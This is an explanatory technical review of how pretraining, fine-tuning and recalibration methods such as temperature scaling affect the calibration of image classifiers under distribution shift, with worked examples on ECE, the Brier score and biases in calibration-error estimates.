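# How pretraining and fine-tuning affect classifier calibration under distribution shift

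## Calibration, shifted data and pretrained classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, a calibrated classifier gets 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence right. Calibration matters when people act on the probability as well as the class. A hospital may pass scans with low-confidence readings to a radiologist, but the radiologist won't see the errors if the wrong readings have high confidence.

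A classifier that is calibrated on one source of data may not be calibrated on another. Photographs from new cameras, drawings, or images with blur and noise usually lower its accuracy, and it stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by as much. In the influential experiments up to 2019, which mostly used networks trained from random starting weights on a single dataset, confidence fell by too little. Many practitioners now start with a model pretrained on a large general collection of images, or of images with captions, and adapt it to their task. Pretraining might reduce the loss of calibration on new data, but adapting the model might undo that benefit.

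### Confidence, calibration error and the confidence gap

Let $Y$ be the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This is called top-label calibration because it concerns only the class with the highest predicted probability. A stricter definition requires the probabilities of all the classes to be calibrated jointly. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the weaker condition because it is more practical.

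The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from this ideal, $E\,|P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}|$. Nobody can compute it directly from a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual estimate sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each:

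$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The confidence gap is simpler: mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. A positive gap means overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence.

In an invented set of 100 predictions, 60 fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.9, and 42 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.7. The other 40 fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.5, and 20 are right. The first bin contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the ECE and the second contributes nothing, so the ECE is 0.12. Overall, mean confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.62, so the confidence gap is also +0.12. The two figures agree only because neither bin is underconfident. If 28 of the 40 had been right, the second bin would be underconfident by 0.2. The ECE would rise to 0.20, but the confidence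 gap would shrink to +0.04 because errors of opposite sign cancel in the gap.

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison bin by bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Overconfident bins lie below the diagonal. (The survey by Wang (2023), *Calibration in Deep Learning*, attaches the labels the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

### Accuracy, ranking and the Brier score

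Calibration is separate from accuracy. If the sixty predictions above had a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the classifier would be calibrated, but its accuracy would still be 0.62. Calibration is also separate from ranking, which is how reliably right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the order of the predictions, so a badly calibrated classifier can rank well.

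A model with the reverse problem, which assigns a confidence of 0.62 to every prediction, is worse. Its ECE on these data is zero, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which predictions to trust, so the hospital would send either every scan to the radiologist or none. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* about a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input.

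The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2,$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of example $i$ and 0 for the others. Lower is better. (Some papers also divide by the number of classes, so absolute values do not always compare.) The score splits into uncertainty, minus resolution, plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how often each outcome occurs. Resolution is the degree to which groups of predictions differ in their outcomes from the overall average, and reliability is the squared calibration error.

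A simplified Brier score, which compares only the confidence with whether the prediction was right, can be calculated for the invented data. With every confidence set to the mean of its group, the original model scores 0.236 − 0.010 + 0.024 = 0.250, where 0.010 is the resolution and 0.024 is the calibration error. The constant model at 0.62 has neither resolution nor calibration error, and scores 0.236. The repaired model, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, scores 0.226. The constant and repaired models both have an ECE of zero, but the repaired model has the better (lower) Brier score because its confidences are informative. The Brier score needs no bins and is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities always give the best expected score.

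The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found it so closely tied to classification error that they subtracted the part predicted by error alone before comparing models. A better Brier score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect only higher accuracy. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason.

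### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

The belief that modern networks are overconfident goes back to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.049 for a 5-layer network of an older design and 0.165 for a 110-layer ResNet, a modern convolutional network. On ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.055. ECE rose with greater depth and width and with weaker regularisation, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these caused the increase.

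The 2017 study offers a mechanism for this miscalibration. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises low probability on the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower that loss further by raising its confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network classified more examples correctly even as its probabilities got worse. The study also includes two early cases of fine-tuning, in which networks that started from ImageNet weights were trained to classify birds and cars. Their ECEs were 0.092 and 0.043, similar to those of the other networks, so pretraining on that scale did not eliminate miscalibration.

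The remedy was temperature scaling. A network produces a logit $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ first:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same. The practitioner picks the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled data. Tuning this one parameter reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 0.013 and that of the ImageNet ResNet to 0.019.

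The method assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose the invented predictions belong to a two-class task, with every confidence exactly 0.9 or 0.5. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which calibrates the classifier. Now suppose that on shifted data only 33 of the 60 confident predictions are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The fitted temperature still gives them a confidence of 0.7. Correcting this group would take a temperature near 11, which can't be estimated from the original validation data because those data only show how overconfident the network was before the shift. Practitioners could fit a new temperature with labelled examples from the new source, but they usually don't have any.

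Minderer and colleagues computed the best temperature at each level of image corruption and found that most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet and became more so as corruption increased. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was instead underconfident on clean images, and its ECE improved under corruption because the general trend towards overconfidence offset its initial underconfidence. A model can therefore have a low ECE on shifted data because its existing bias happens to offset the effect of a particular strength of shift.

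Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on several datasets and measured calibration as they distorted the test data. They corrupted images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. For Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random tokens. They also tested ensembles, which average the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

| Median ECE over the shifted test sets | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
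|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo, randomised inputs | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse with stronger shift, whatever the method. Temperature scaling helped on images but did harm on Criteo. Even on images, it lost much of its effect under severe shift, and ECE on ImageNet was still 0.129 or more for a quarter of the corrupted test sets. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. By the end of 2019, the standard view was therefore that modern networks are overconfident, that shift makes them more so, and that a correction fitted beforehand only partly fixes the problem. None of the ImageNet networks behind that table had been pretrained on a larger dataset.

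### The benchmarks for shifted data

Shifted data here means data with the same classes as the training data but inputs that differ in source, style or quality. It excludes images of things outside those classes, for which no prediction could be right. In-distribution data is test data from the same source as the task's training or fine-tuning data. For most of the image results, this is the ImageNet validation set.

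Five test sets supply most of the evidence on natural shift:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, gathered by a close copy of the original ImageNet procedure. It is the mildest of the five.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions (cartoons, sculptures and the like) of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, which its makers selected because a 50-layer ResNet found them hard.
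- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, viewpoints and rooms.

The usual score under natural shift is an average over the five rather different test sets. ImageNet-A is difficult by construction for any network that makes the same mistakes as that ResNet. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Minderer and colleagues followed the custom of discarding the logits of the other 800 classes before computing probabilities. This raises the probability of every remaining class, so ECEs on these sets are comparable only between studies that do the same.

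Unlike the five, ImageNet-C adds synthetic damage, such as blur, pixelation and compression artefacts, to the ordinary ImageNet test images. It has 15 standard types of damage at five severities, so experimenters can raise the severity step by step while keeping the image content fixed. However, Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on synthetic corruptions may not hold for real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks whose shifts include new hospital scanners, different staining protocols and new locations for wildlife cameras. They also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-distribution. A study that reports calibration only on shifted data can miss this trade-off.

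### From a pretrained model to a classifier

A pretrained image model consists mainly of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Several methods can turn the model into a classifier, and they differ in how much of the model they change.

A zero-shot classifier uses a pretrained model without changing its weights. The model must have been trained on images together with text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The user writes out the class names, and the model picks the name whose text features are closest to the image's features. This requires no labelled examples of the task.

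A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits one linear layer to its features, using the task's labels. Full fine-tuning adds a classification head and updates all the encoder's weights along with it. It usually gives the highest in-distribution accuracy and lets the model move furthest from its pretrained state.

Prompt tuning and adapters lie in between. In image-text models, prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with numerical vectors and learns these vectors from a few labelled examples, while the encoders stay frozen. Adapters are small layers added inside the frozen model or after it, and training updates only these layers.

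A test set that is shifted relative to ImageNet may be unusual for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet but fairly ordinary for the zero-shot model it started from. CLIP, for example, never trained on the ImageNet labels, and its pretraining images came from the web and may well have included plenty of sketches and cartoons. This difference in training data may account for part of any difference in calibration between the two models.

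### Why estimates of ECE mislead

Comparisons between these classifiers mostly rest on the binned ECE, and that estimate has two biases with opposite signs.

Binning can lower the estimate of expected calibration error (ECE). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model predicts an event with probability 1/4 half the time and 3/4 the other half, but the event is always a fair coin toss. Every prediction is off by 1/4, so the true ECE is 1/4. With a single bin, the average prediction is 1/2, which matches the event's frequency, so the estimated ECE is zero. This happens because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error.

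Test sets are finite, however, and this pushes the estimate up. The accuracy in a bin scatters around its true value by chance, and the absolute value in the formula turns scatter in either direction into apparent error. Minderer and colleagues work this out for the squared version of ECE. Let $C$ be the confidence and $A$ equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a bin with $n_m$ predictions the expected squared gap is

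$$(\text{true gap})^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(C - A)}{n_m}.$$

The second term remains even if the true gap is zero. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases the bias. The term also depends on accuracy, because the variance of $A$ is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. If two models are both above 50% accuracy, the less accurate one generally gets the larger upward bias.

Shifted data makes this worse because accuracy is lower there and the test sets are often small. With 100 bins of equal size, the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A leave 75 per bin. In a bin at confidence 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 0.046 by chance. The 40,000 ImageNet images that Minderer and colleagues used leave 400 per bin, which reduces that gap to about 0.02. Some of the apparent rise in ECE from ImageNet to ImageNet-A can therefore come from the smaller test set.

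Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They drew samples of 200 from a perfectly calibrated model and applied the common estimator, which uses 15 bins of equal width. Across a million repetitions, the estimate was well above zero, although the true error was zero. The bias also affects which recalibration method looks best. When they compared three methods on each of ten networks, the common estimator agreed with their reference answer for three networks. Their own estimator, which uses equally filled bins and sets the number of bins from the data, agreed for seven. The reference answer is itself a fit to the data, so the seven agreements are weaker evidence than they appear, but this is unlikely to explain the common estimator's poor result.

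In the most awkward result for the study of pretraining, Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins used to compute ECE can determine whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated. They took ResNets that differed in size, amount of pretraining data and length of pretraining, fine-tuned them all on ImageNet, and applied temperature scaling. ECE and classification error then lay almost on a straight line, which rose or fell depending on the number of bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the reversal on CIFAR-100 with 5 bins against 2,000.

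Lu and colleagues also show how a worse model can score better on the estimate. Suppose there are $n$ events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that predicts each true probability gets a measured error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ with $m$ bins, purely from sampling. A model that predicts 1/2 every time puts every event in one bin and gets an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 bins, the uninformative model's measured error is about ten times smaller.

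Statisticians have proposed several fixes. Roelofs and colleagues recommend equally filled bins and estimators that subtract the expected sampling error. Lu and colleagues use a squared error, with a small correction for the top-label case, and their rankings stay more stable as the number of bins changes. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a second classifier trained to predict whether the stated probability is too high or too low. These methods don't correct published figures that used the older method. Comparisons of those figures are more reliable when they share a test set and bins than when they come from different papers, and a difference of 0.01 between models of unequal accuracy is weak evidence. Minderer and colleagues suggest reading ECE together with accuracy, because the ranking by ECE alone shifted between estimators, while the set of models that no other model beat on both measures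 rarely changed.

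## Whether pretraining improves calibration under shift

People who say that pretraining improves calibration may mean one of three things. The first is that a pretrained network is better calibrated on shifted data than a network trained from random weights. The second is that more pretraining gives better calibration than less. The third is that the kind of pretraining matters, including its images, labels and training objective. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, comparing two pretrained networks can't show whether either is better calibrated than one trained from scratch.

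### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

The idea that pretraining helps calibration goes back to Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). They reported that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 were better calibrated than networks trained on those datasets alone. However, they measured calibration on the ordinary CIFAR test images, so the result does not show whether the improvement holds under distribution shift.

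Roschewitz and colleagues made the comparison on shifted data. For chest X-rays, they trained classifiers on 129,732 images from one collection and tested them on 25,000 from another. For mammography, they trained on images from one scanner model and tested on images from five other scanner models and on a different image type from the original scanner. For DomainNet, which has 345 object classes, they trained on photographs and tested on clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

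For each of the eight tasks, the team trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four pretrained encoders. DINOv2 and MAE were pretrained on unlabeled images, and CLIP and SigLIP on captioned images. For the medical tasks, the team added a fifth encoder, BioMedCLIP, which was pretrained on biomedical images and text.

Under shift, the fine-tuned models were better calibrated than the models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the team applied. The baseline was fairly demanding because the models trained from scratch already used one of the strongest recalibration methods in the study. The advantage was clearest in the Brier score, but part of that gain reflects the fine-tuned models' higher accuracy, so the improvement in ECE is better evidence. The fine-tuned models were also better calibrated in-distribution, so they avoided the trade-off between in-distribution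 calibration and calibration under shift that was common elsewhere in the study.

The pretrained encoders were larger than several of the networks trained from scratch, so size could have explained the difference. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this by comparing two copies of ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, one starting from random weights and the other from DINOv2's. The pretrained copy was better calibrated. Among the models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased, so greater size alone would have made the pretrained encoders' calibration worse.

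The ViT-B trained from scratch is a weak baseline, though. Vision transformers usually need a lot of data, and one of the eight tasks has only 37,570 training images. Some of pretraining's benefit may come from having enough images to train the architecture properly. This matters little to a practitioner with a dataset of that size, because pretraining is the only way to get the extra data.

Overlap between the pretraining and test images could explain part of the gain on DomainNet's sketches and clip art. Web images are less likely to include mammograms from a particular scanner or tissue slides with a particular stain, so the medical tasks are better evidence that pretraining helps on unfamiliar inputs.

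### Which shifts pretraining can help with

Pretraining helps more with some shifts than others. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, studied accuracy rather than calibration, but part of their argument carries over. They plotted accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy for 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, and the points fell nearly on a straight line. They then measured how far above that line 55 pretrained networks were after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, some were well above it. On ImageNet-V2, the best was only 1.8 percentage points above it, although the largest network had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

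Their explanation starts from logistic regression, the simplest two-class classifier. Suppose all training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ of the input space, because some features never vary in the training data. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term, $w^*$, depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to $W$. Training never changes this part because every training input lies in $W$. Pretraining, which sets $w_{\text{init}}$, can therefore change the classifier's behaviour only on inputs that lie outside $W$.

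The theorem applies to confidence as well as accuracy, because the confidence of a logistic regression depends only on $\hat{w}^\top x$. Suppose, for example, that each input has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the class 88% of the time. The second is always 0 in the training data. Training gives $w^* = (2, 0)$, which yields a confidence of 0.88 on every training input, so the classifier is calibrated. On shifted data, the second coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the class.

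If the second starting weight was 3, it is still 3 after training. On shifted inputs whose first coordinate is +1, the logit is 5 for half of them and −1 for the other half. For the first half, the classifier has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 88% of the time. For the second half, it predicts the other class with a confidence of 0.73 and is right 12% of the time. The results are symmetric for inputs whose first coordinate is −1. Overall accuracy is 0.50 and mean confidence is 0.86, a confidence gap of +0.36. If pretraining had instead set the second weight to 0, accuracy and confidence would both have stayed at 0.88.

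Pretraining can't fix problems inside the subspace $W$. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A classifier that relies on the setting will be confidently wrong when the proportions reverse, even though it has seen cats outdoors before. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps only with shifts outside $W$ by altering ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuning pretrained vision transformers on each version. Pretraining helped when the shifted images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. It gave almost no benefit when a tint that predicted the class in training no longer did, or when the class frequencies changed. Deep networks have no clean subspace like $W$, so whether the same pattern holds for calibration still needs testing. The pattern suggests that studies of new scanners or new drawing styles will show larger gains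 from pretraining than studies of biased training data.

### More pretraining against less

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families on 79 ImageNet-scale test sets. The main comparisons include:

- BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on labelled images;
- ViT, the vision transformers, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, both also pretrained on large labelled datasets;
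- SimCLR, a family of ResNets pretrained without labels;
- ResNeXt-WSL, convolutional networks pretrained on social media images with their hashtags as labels.

All of these then trained on ImageNet. CLIP, which the study tested zero-shot, was the exception.

To isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data, the team compared BiT models pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes. The ECEs below are for ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling.

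| BiT model | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50x1 (smaller) | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
| R101x3 (larger) | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on ECE. Because training length also differed across the three datasets, further experiments varied the number of images and the number of training steps separately. The number of images again had no clear effect on calibration, but longer pretraining made it slightly worse. For R101x3, longer pretraining lowered the classification error from 0.232 to 0.176 but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

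With 100 bins and 40,000 images, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 by chance, so small true differences are hard to detect with this test. Temperature scaling before the comparison also removes any average overconfidence on clean data. The flat result therefore applies only to miscalibration that a single temperature can't correct, and only on in-distribution images.

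Under shift, Minderer and colleagues studied model size instead of the amount of pretraining data. On ordinary ImageNet, the larger models in most families had slightly higher ECEs. On ImageNet-C, this trend reversed as the corruption became more severe, especially after temperature scaling, so the larger models were better calibrated. This doesn't show that a larger pretraining dataset has the same effect, because the models in each family mostly had the same pretraining data.

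Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) studied both factors on shifted data in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. They fine-tuned each of 100 publicly available pretrained models, with between 3 million and about 600 million parameters, on five datasets. Four of the datasets mix several sources or styles of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the fifth contains tissue slides from five hospitals. The team held out one source as the shifted test set and trained on the rest. They chose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation by accuracy on in-distribution data, as a practitioner would have to.

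ECE on the held-out source fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also fell when the same architecture was pretrained on a larger dataset. Both trends held with a second calibration measure, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions. However, VGG networks (an old convolutional design) and MLP-Mixers did not follow the size trend, and EfficientNets were poorly calibrated on the shifted data after fine-tuning. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that EfficientNets fit ImageNet too closely, because an automated search chose their components to maximise accuracy on it.

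The two studies' seemingly contradictory results are compatible for a few reasons. The most obvious is that the BiT models' ECEs come from ordinary ImageNet images, while Naganuma and colleagues measured ECE on held-out sources. Pretraining data could make no difference on familiar images and still help on unfamiliar ones. The theorem about logistic regression describes this situation.

Accuracy probably explains much of the rest. Suppose two models both have a mean confidence of 0.85 on shifted data, and better pretraining raises the accuracy of one from 0.70 to 0.80. Its confidence gap falls from +0.15 to +0.05, although its confidence hasn't changed. Minderer and colleagues found a strong link between accuracy and calibration across shifted test sets. Within some model families, a power law of the form $\text{ECE} = a \times \text{error}^k$ fitted the results well. Naganuma and colleagues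 report accuracy gains large enough to matter. On the held-out source of OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the best pretrained model reached 87.4%, while a ResNet-50 reached 64.7% with the best of the specialised training algorithms.

Another difference is that the BiT comparison uses temperature-scaled probabilities, whereas Naganuma and colleagues report the ECE of the fine-tuned models without temperature scaling. If larger pretraining datasets mainly reduce average overconfidence, their benefit would appear in Naganuma and colleagues' results, but temperature scaling would hide it in the BiT comparison.

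A small part of the trend may come from the ECE estimator, which is biased upward, and more so for less accurate models. PACS, one of the five datasets, has 9,991 images from four sources, or about 2,500 per source. With that many images in 15 equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an estimated ECE of about 0.03 at 70% accuracy and 0.02 at 90%.

The evidence on dataset size also covers a narrower range than the main finding suggests. Most of the models were pretrained on between 1.4 million and 14 million images, and the larger datasets also had far more classes, so either the number of images or their variety could explain the trend. Naganuma and colleagues avoided models pretrained on billions of web images because those images might include the test data, and they treated CLIP separately for the same reason. This choice makes the trend more trustworthy but leaves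 open whether it continues at the scale of current web datasets.

Longer pretraining or greater size slightly worsens in-distribution calibration, but for someone choosing a model, this rarely outweighs the gain in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the combined cost of errors and referrals when a user can refer low-confidence cases to a person at a fixed cost. They compared a large BiT model with a small one whose error was 0.08 higher but whose ECE was 0.009 lower. The large model had the lower combined cost as long as the user referred no more than 70% of cases.

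### The kind of pretraining

Minderer and colleagues also found differences that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining could explain. After temperature scaling, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL had higher ECEs than BiT at the same accuracy. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, so SimCLR's pretraining without labels is a plausible cause. ResNeXt-WSL's result is harder to interpret because its architecture differs somewhat from BiT's and its labels are noisier. ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy, even though all three learned from large labelled datasets, and their calibration got worse more slowly on ImageNet-C. The team therefore suspected that architecture matters more than pretraining, but offered this as speculation because the families also differ in their training recipes.

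In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on satellite and aerial images helps most with such images, as many specialists would expect. They compared eight encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images with seven general-purpose encoders pretrained on natural images, and with a baseline of random features. They froze every encoder, trained a linear probe on each using clean images, and then corrupted the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five severities.

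The Earth-observation and general-purpose encoders were practically equal on clean images. Averaged over four classification datasets, the Earth-observation encoders had an accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034, against 0.839 and 0.038 for the general-purpose ones. But the Earth-observation encoders became more overconfident than the general-purpose ones in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. This doesn't weaken the case for pretraining over random weights, because random features did worse than every learned encoder under the heaviest cloud.

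The encoders did not all receive the same input, because some datasets have extra spectral bands and the team used whichever set of bands gave each encoder the best accuracy. This could explain the difference. But the difference was if anything larger on the two datasets that contain only ordinary colour images. On clean images from these datasets, ECE was 0.023 for the Earth-observation encoders and 0.024 for the others. Under cloud of middle severity, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively.

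Lehmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the features, using a similarity score where 1 means that corruption leaves the features' geometry intact. The score was about 0.82 for Earth-observation encoders and 0.61 for general-purpose ones, so the Earth-observation encoders' features changed less under corruption, but accuracy fell just as much. The features are the linear probe's only input, so if they hardly change, its confidence hardly changes either. In line with this, on images whose features had changed a lot, about 14% of the Earth-observation encoders' predictions were wrong and highly confident, compared with 6% for the other encoders.

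The team presents this mechanism as a hypothesis. The measurements are correlations from a single random seed. An encoder's stability correlated positively with its increase in ECE in all 15 conditions, but the median correlation was only 0.39, and six reached conventional statistical significance. The two groups of encoders also differ in training objective as well as in their images. Most of the Earth-observation encoders learned to reconstruct hidden parts of their input, whereas most of the general-purpose ones learned from labels. The training objective could be responsible instead of the subject of the images, and the groups are too unevenly composed to separate the two explanations.

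The best-calibrated encoder also changed with the type of corruption. Swin-T, a small transformer pretrained on natural images, had an ECE of 0.09 under middle-severity cloud, the lowest of all 16 encoders. Its ECE was also 0.09 under motion blur of the same severity, but there it ranked in the middle. The ECE ranking on clean images barely predicted the ranking under cloud.

### Underconfident networks that look robust

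The experiments up to 2019 found that networks were overconfident on clean data and became more so under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer ImageNet networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a Swin transformer and ViT-B), and found that the newer networks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Their underconfidence gave them high ECEs. On clean ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT-B (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038).

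The newer networks' calibration seemed to improve under shift. On ImageNet-V2 their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruption became more severe, although their accuracy fell too. As with EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, this happened because shift moved every network towards overconfidence, which at first offset the newer networks' underconfidence.

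A hypothetical network illustrates the effect of correcting the underconfidence on clean data. Suppose, for simplicity, that the task has two classes and the network makes every prediction on a given test set with the same confidence. The ECE is then the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. A temperature of 0.67 raises the clean confidence from 0.77 to 0.86, which matches the accuracy.

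| Test data | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Moderate shift | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| Severe shift | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.59 | +0.09 |

Before the correction, the network is underconfident on clean data. Moderate shift lowers its accuracy to near its confidence, so it is almost calibrated there. The correction eliminates the calibration error on clean data but makes the network overconfident on both shifted sets. Even without the correction, the network appears robust only until the shift is severe enough to push its accuracy below its confidence.

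EVA behaved similarly. At the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. The more elaborate recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised its ECE there, and recalibration did harm even on the much milder ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt started out more underconfident, so recalibration still helped it on ImageNet-V2, where its original confidence was too low, but made its calibration worse on ImageNet-A. ViT-B and ResNet-50 benefited on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. They were overconfident before the shift and more so after it, so lowering their confidence was the right correction in both cases, even if it didn't go far enough.

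The starting point explains only part of the difference, because the newer networks had lower ECEs under severe shift than the older ones even after recalibration on clean data. Their confidence gap also changed less as the images got worse. In the invented example, the gap changes by 0.07, from −0.09 on clean data to −0.02 under moderate shift. An overconfident network whose gap changed by 0.15 would be more sensitive to the shift, whatever its initial gap. The change in the gap is therefore a fairer measure of robustness than raw ECE on shifted data, which can be low because a network's initial underconfidence offsets the effect of the shift.

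The satellite study shows a similar trade-off. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, a classifier that represents uncertainty about its weights, ECE roughly halved under severe cloud but tripled on clean images. A method that lowers confidence everywhere would produce this pattern.

### Whether pretraining or regularisation causes the underconfidence

The newer networks in the study by Hekler and colleagues combine large-scale pretraining with recent architectures, heavier data augmentation and stronger regularisation. Any of these could lower confidence, and the team did not settle the cause. The pretraining histories of the six networks offer some evidence about it.

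| Network | Training before ImageNet's 1,000 classes | Calibration on clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | Underconfident |
| BEiT-B | ImageNet-22k, first with masked images, then with labels | Underconfident |
| EVA-S | ImageNet-22k, with masked images | Underconfident |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | Overconfident |
| Swin-S3-B | None | Overconfident |
| ResNet-50 | None | Overconfident |

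ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are versions of the same collection, with about 14 million images each, so ViT-B had pretraining on a similar scale to ConvNeXt's without becoming underconfident. This counterexample shows that large-scale pretraining isn't sufficient on its own to cause underconfidence, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining, because the two architectures also differ. The ViT-B probably had lighter augmentation too. Naganuma and colleagues list two public versions of ViT-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The one with a newer recipe of augmentation and regularisation reaches 84.5% on ImageNet, and the one without it reaches 81.8%, the accuracy that Hekler and colleagues report.

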